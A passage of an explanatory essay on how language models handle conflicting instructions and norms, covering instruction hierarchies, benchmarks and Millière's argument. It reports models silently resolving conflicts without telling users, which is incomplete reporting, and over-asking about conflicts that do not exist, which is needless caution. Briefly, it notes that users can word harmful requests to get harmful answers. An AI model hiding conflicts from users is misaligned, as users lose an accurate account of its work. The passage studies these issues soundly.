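In another experiment, the models received conflicting instructions and had to carry them out. When there were one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned them in 45% of cases. It asked the user what to do in 36%, and in 9% it chose a solution and told the user. DeepSeek-R1, the best at detecting conflicts, also usually didn't mention them. A user who asked for an email of both five and ten sentences might therefore receive five sentences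 and never realise that the instructions conflicted.

A prompt that told the models to look for conflicts and ask about them helped, but it also led them to ask when there was no conflict. GPT-4o asked about 96% of the instructions with a conflict and about 40% of those without one. For Claude 3.5 Haiku the figures were 84% and 22%.

When the models did not ask, they were more likely to follow the later constraint. This looks like *lex posterior*, though nobody had told them to apply it. Within a single message, the order of two sentences is weak evidence that the writer changed their mind.

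These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well behave better. The benchmark has a more lasting limitation, because He and colleagues deliberately rewrote ambiguous conflicts. Their example is an email that must be 150 to 200 words long and also "brief". Whether those demands conflict depends on what "brief" means, just as the conflict between the gift rules depends on what counts as criticism. The benchmark therefore leaves out the most common kind of conflict between rules of thumb.

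### A ranking written in prose

Companies that train language models publish guidelines that rank instructions by their source, so that the model doesn't have to resolve every conflict itself. Researchers call such a ranking an instruction hierarchy. It applies *lex superior* in prose written for a language model.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each instruction a level of authority. From highest to lowest, the levels are:

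1. Root: fixed rules that nobody else can override.
2. System: further rules from OpenAI, which can vary between products.
3. Developer: instructions from a company that builds a product on the model.
4. User: instructions from the person who uses the product.
5. Guideline: defaults that even a hint can override.

Text that the model finds on a web page or receives from another program has no authority. If the developer of a recipe app tells the model to discuss only cooking and a user asks for tax advice, the developer's instruction takes priority.

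An instruction no longer applies if it is "superseded by an instruction in a later message at the same level". Authority therefore comes before date, as it does for Bobbio. For conflicts between two root rules, OpenAI wrote that "the model should default to inaction." This usually works because most root rules are prohibitions, and a model can obey all of those by doing nothing. Inaction wouldn't help the recipient of the jumper, because staying silent when asked "Do you like it?" would also convey an answer.

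Anthropic uses specificity to rank some norms for its model Claude. It published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and may add guidelines on matters such as medical advice or cybersecurity, which it wants Claude to give priority "over more general forms of helpfulness". Its reason is that the guidelines often contain detailed knowledge that Claude would otherwise lack, which resembles Dzierżon's explanation of why particular decrees prevail in canon law. But the guidelines "should never conflict with the constitution as a whole", so the specific norm prevails only within limits that a higher and more general one sets.

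Applying these orderings still takes judgement. Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, a higher instruction overrides a lower one that conflicts with its wording or the intention behind it. A user who asks for a realistic pirate therefore overrides the guideline against swearing, even without mentioning swearing. A logic program would need a separate rule for the pirate.

OpenAI replaced this text on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version is built around five values, partly so that models can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version has an updated chain of command and a new default on following relevant social norms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to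 the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

An instruction hierarchy works because each instruction arrives in a message with a known sender and a place in the conversation, which serve as the issuer and date that rules of thumb lack. If a user pastes "You should tell a friend the truth when they ask your opinion" and "You shouldn't criticise a gift" into one message, both have the user's authority and neither is in a later message, so the 2025 ordering doesn't rank them. A default of following social norms doesn't help either, since both rules are social norms.

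### Whose instruction prevails

Publishing a ranking doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as writing in the past tense or the present tense. One constraint went in the system message, where developers usually give their instructions, and the opposite one went in the user's message. A simple program then checked which constraint the model had followed.

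Given only one constraint, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When two constraints conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system message ranged from 10% to 96%.

Those figures don't show whether the models gave the system message any authority, because a model might favour whichever constraint comes first. To check this, the researchers also put both constraints in the user's message and compared the results. Moving a constraint from the user's message to the system message raised obedience to it by 45 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B and 20 points for gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it by 26 and 29 points for two Llama models.

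In two other models, the system message made almost no difference. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, has no separate place for a system message in its input format, so the developer's text becomes part of the user's. It commented on the contradiction in 34% of its answers, far more than any other model, but showed no preference for the developer. Balp-Straffon and colleagues think the input format may explain the lack of preference. If so, the model couldn't apply *lex superior* because its input didn't show who had issued which instruction.

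The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the model that followed the system message only 10% of the time, recorded just before it began to answer. The best classifier predicted which constraint would prevail with 97% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the constraints involved and the wording of the messages reached 80%. The activations therefore contain information about the outcome that isn't apparent from the instructions alone.

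The signal predicts which instruction *will* prevail, but that doesn't show that the model represents which one *ought* to prevail, because any model that sometimes follows one side and sometimes the other must differ internally between the two cases. Changing the outcome was also harder than predicting it. On four of the conflicts, adding a suitable vector to the activations raised the share of coherent answers that obeyed the system message from 13% to 53%. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to about 16%.

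All 41 pairs concern format, wording, style or similar features, because a program can check these. Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether their findings about the model's internals extend to conflicts of meaning or safety.

### Following a ranking and choosing one

A model that obeys the developer over the user is applying a ranking it was given. Deciding whether candour matters more than tact when nobody has ranked them takes a different ability, and a model could be good at one task and bad at the other.

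Models have become better at following a stated ranking. OpenAI measured its models' compliance with the *Model Spec* and found an overall rate of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the much later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The improvements included better adherence to the chain of command.

An experiment with social norms supports the same conclusion. Abrams and colleagues also gave language models their household scenes with ambiguous requests, such as "hand me the mug". GPT-4.1 chose the expected object 57% of the time when given only a description of the scene, and 99.6% of the time when the prompt also contained a formal version of the scene and a list of the norms and priorities. The average for twelve models rose from about 44% to 70.5%. Adding the formal version without the norms made almost no difference on average, so the improvement came mainly from the norms and priorities.

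The 57% is much weaker evidence of whether GPT-4.1 can choose a sensible ranking, because it covers nine categories of scene, only two of which involve a conflict. People also disagreed about the conflict scenes, so a model that chooses a different ranking from the researchers hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

*Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) measures how far two free-form answers to a social dilemma, from people or models, agree on a solution, without fixing a ranking of norms in advance. It uses 3,000 dilemmas collected in Danish. Agreement was higher for topics such as shared homes and quarrels between neighbours. The method can show whether a model would settle a dilemma as a particular person would, but not which norms either of them considered or whether they reached the same solution for the same reason.

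Before a model can rank the norms in a real situation, it may have to work out what they are, and this can introduce new conflicts. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether models can infer norms from social interaction. For each of 50 norms, the models stated the rules they had inferred. Only 34% of the rules from GPT-5.6 Sol were at least partly correct. Claude Opus 5 frequently stated four or more rules for a single norm. Across the models, the extra rules were often unsupported or contradictory. If a program used these rules as its norms, many of the conflicts it had to settle could be between rules that nobody holds.

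Experiments from 2026 cover social norms as well as formatting, and one includes explicit conflicts. But none of these studies gives a model two rules of thumb, such as the ones about candour and gifts, and compares its ranking with people's rankings and reasons. The evidence that models can follow a ranking is therefore much better than the evidence about how well they choose one.

### Habits or deliberation?

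Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that language models lack the reasoning they would need to choose well between conflicting norms. Companies train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, largely by rewarding the answers that people prefer. These norms can conflict, for example when the most helpful answer would also be dangerous. In Millière's view, such training only strengthens habits of response, and when two habits conflict, the wording of the request determines which one prevails. Someone who wants a harmful answer can therefore word the request to get one.

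People have habits of this kind too, but they can notice a conflict and stop to think about it. Suppose a colleague urgently asks an employee for access to confidential files. The employee can consider what would happen if they refused, and whether they could help in another way. Millière accepts that people often fail to do this when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, and concludes only that people are generally harder to manipulate than language models.

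Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like deliberation. Millière replies that this reasoning often misses the conflict, ranks the norms inconsistently or has little effect on the final answer. Genuine deliberation would require at least:

1. reliable detection of conflicts, even in new situations;
2. an accurate assessment of how relevant and how strong each norm is;
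3. a principled resolution that weighs the norms explicitly;
4. behaviour that matches the result.

The experiments by He and colleagues suggest that the best models of 2025 partly met the first requirement. When asked to look for conflicts, the models found most of them, though these were explicit contradictions in familiar kinds of task. The experiments also give Millière some support on the fourth requirement, since DeepSeek-R1 identified conflicts very well but seldom mentioned them when writing a text. The model may have looked for conflicts only when asked, so this isn't quite inconsistency. The tendency to obey the later constraint also fits the claim that superficial features of a request can decide the outcome.

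The better compliance rates at OpenAI show that newer models follow a published ranking more reliably, but Millière could answer that this is just another habit. A reliable habit may still be enough where people have already ranked the norms, because they did the weighing when they wrote the ranking. OpenAI has explained that it wants models to follow the chain of command, not to pursue the benefit of humanity autonomously. The model must still judge whether a norm applies at all, for instance whether a request is really dangerous, and a persuasive user can try to influence that judgement too.

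For rules of thumb without a ranking, the second and third requirements matter most, and they are the hardest to test. An "accurate" assessment of a norm's strength presupposes that there is a correct one, and people may not agree on it. But researchers can test whether a model's choice depends on things that clearly shouldn't matter. They could give a model the rules about candour and gifts in both orders and in several wordings, and ask each time what the recipient should say about the ugly jumper. If the model favoured whichever rule came last, it would not be weighing them. A stable answer would be better, but it wouldn't prove that the model had deliberated, since an extended SocialBot would forbid the recipient to call the jumper ugly in either order without weighing the rules.
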